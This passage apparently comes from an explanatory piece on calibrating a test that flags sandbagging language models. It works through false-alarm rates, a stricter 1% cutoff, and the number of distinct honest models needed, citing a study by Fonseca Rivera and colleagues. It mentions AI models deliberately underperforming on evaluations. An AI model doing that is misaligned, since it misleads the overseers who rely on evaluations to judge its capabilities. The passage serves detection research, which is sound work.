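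The other option is a stricter cutoff. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1% and the test still caught 90% of sandbagging models, nearly half of the flags would be correct, although in practice a stricter cutoff would catch fewer of those models. Setting it would also take many more honest models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their cutoff using 171 models, about 17 of which fell below it, and the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be about 6% to 15%. With the same 171 models, a 1% cutoff would depend on the one or two most extreme. Getting 17 models below a 1% cutoff would take about 1,700 models, and they would need to be reasonably distinct, unlike the 1,000 leaderboard entries that came from 50 combinations of family and size.
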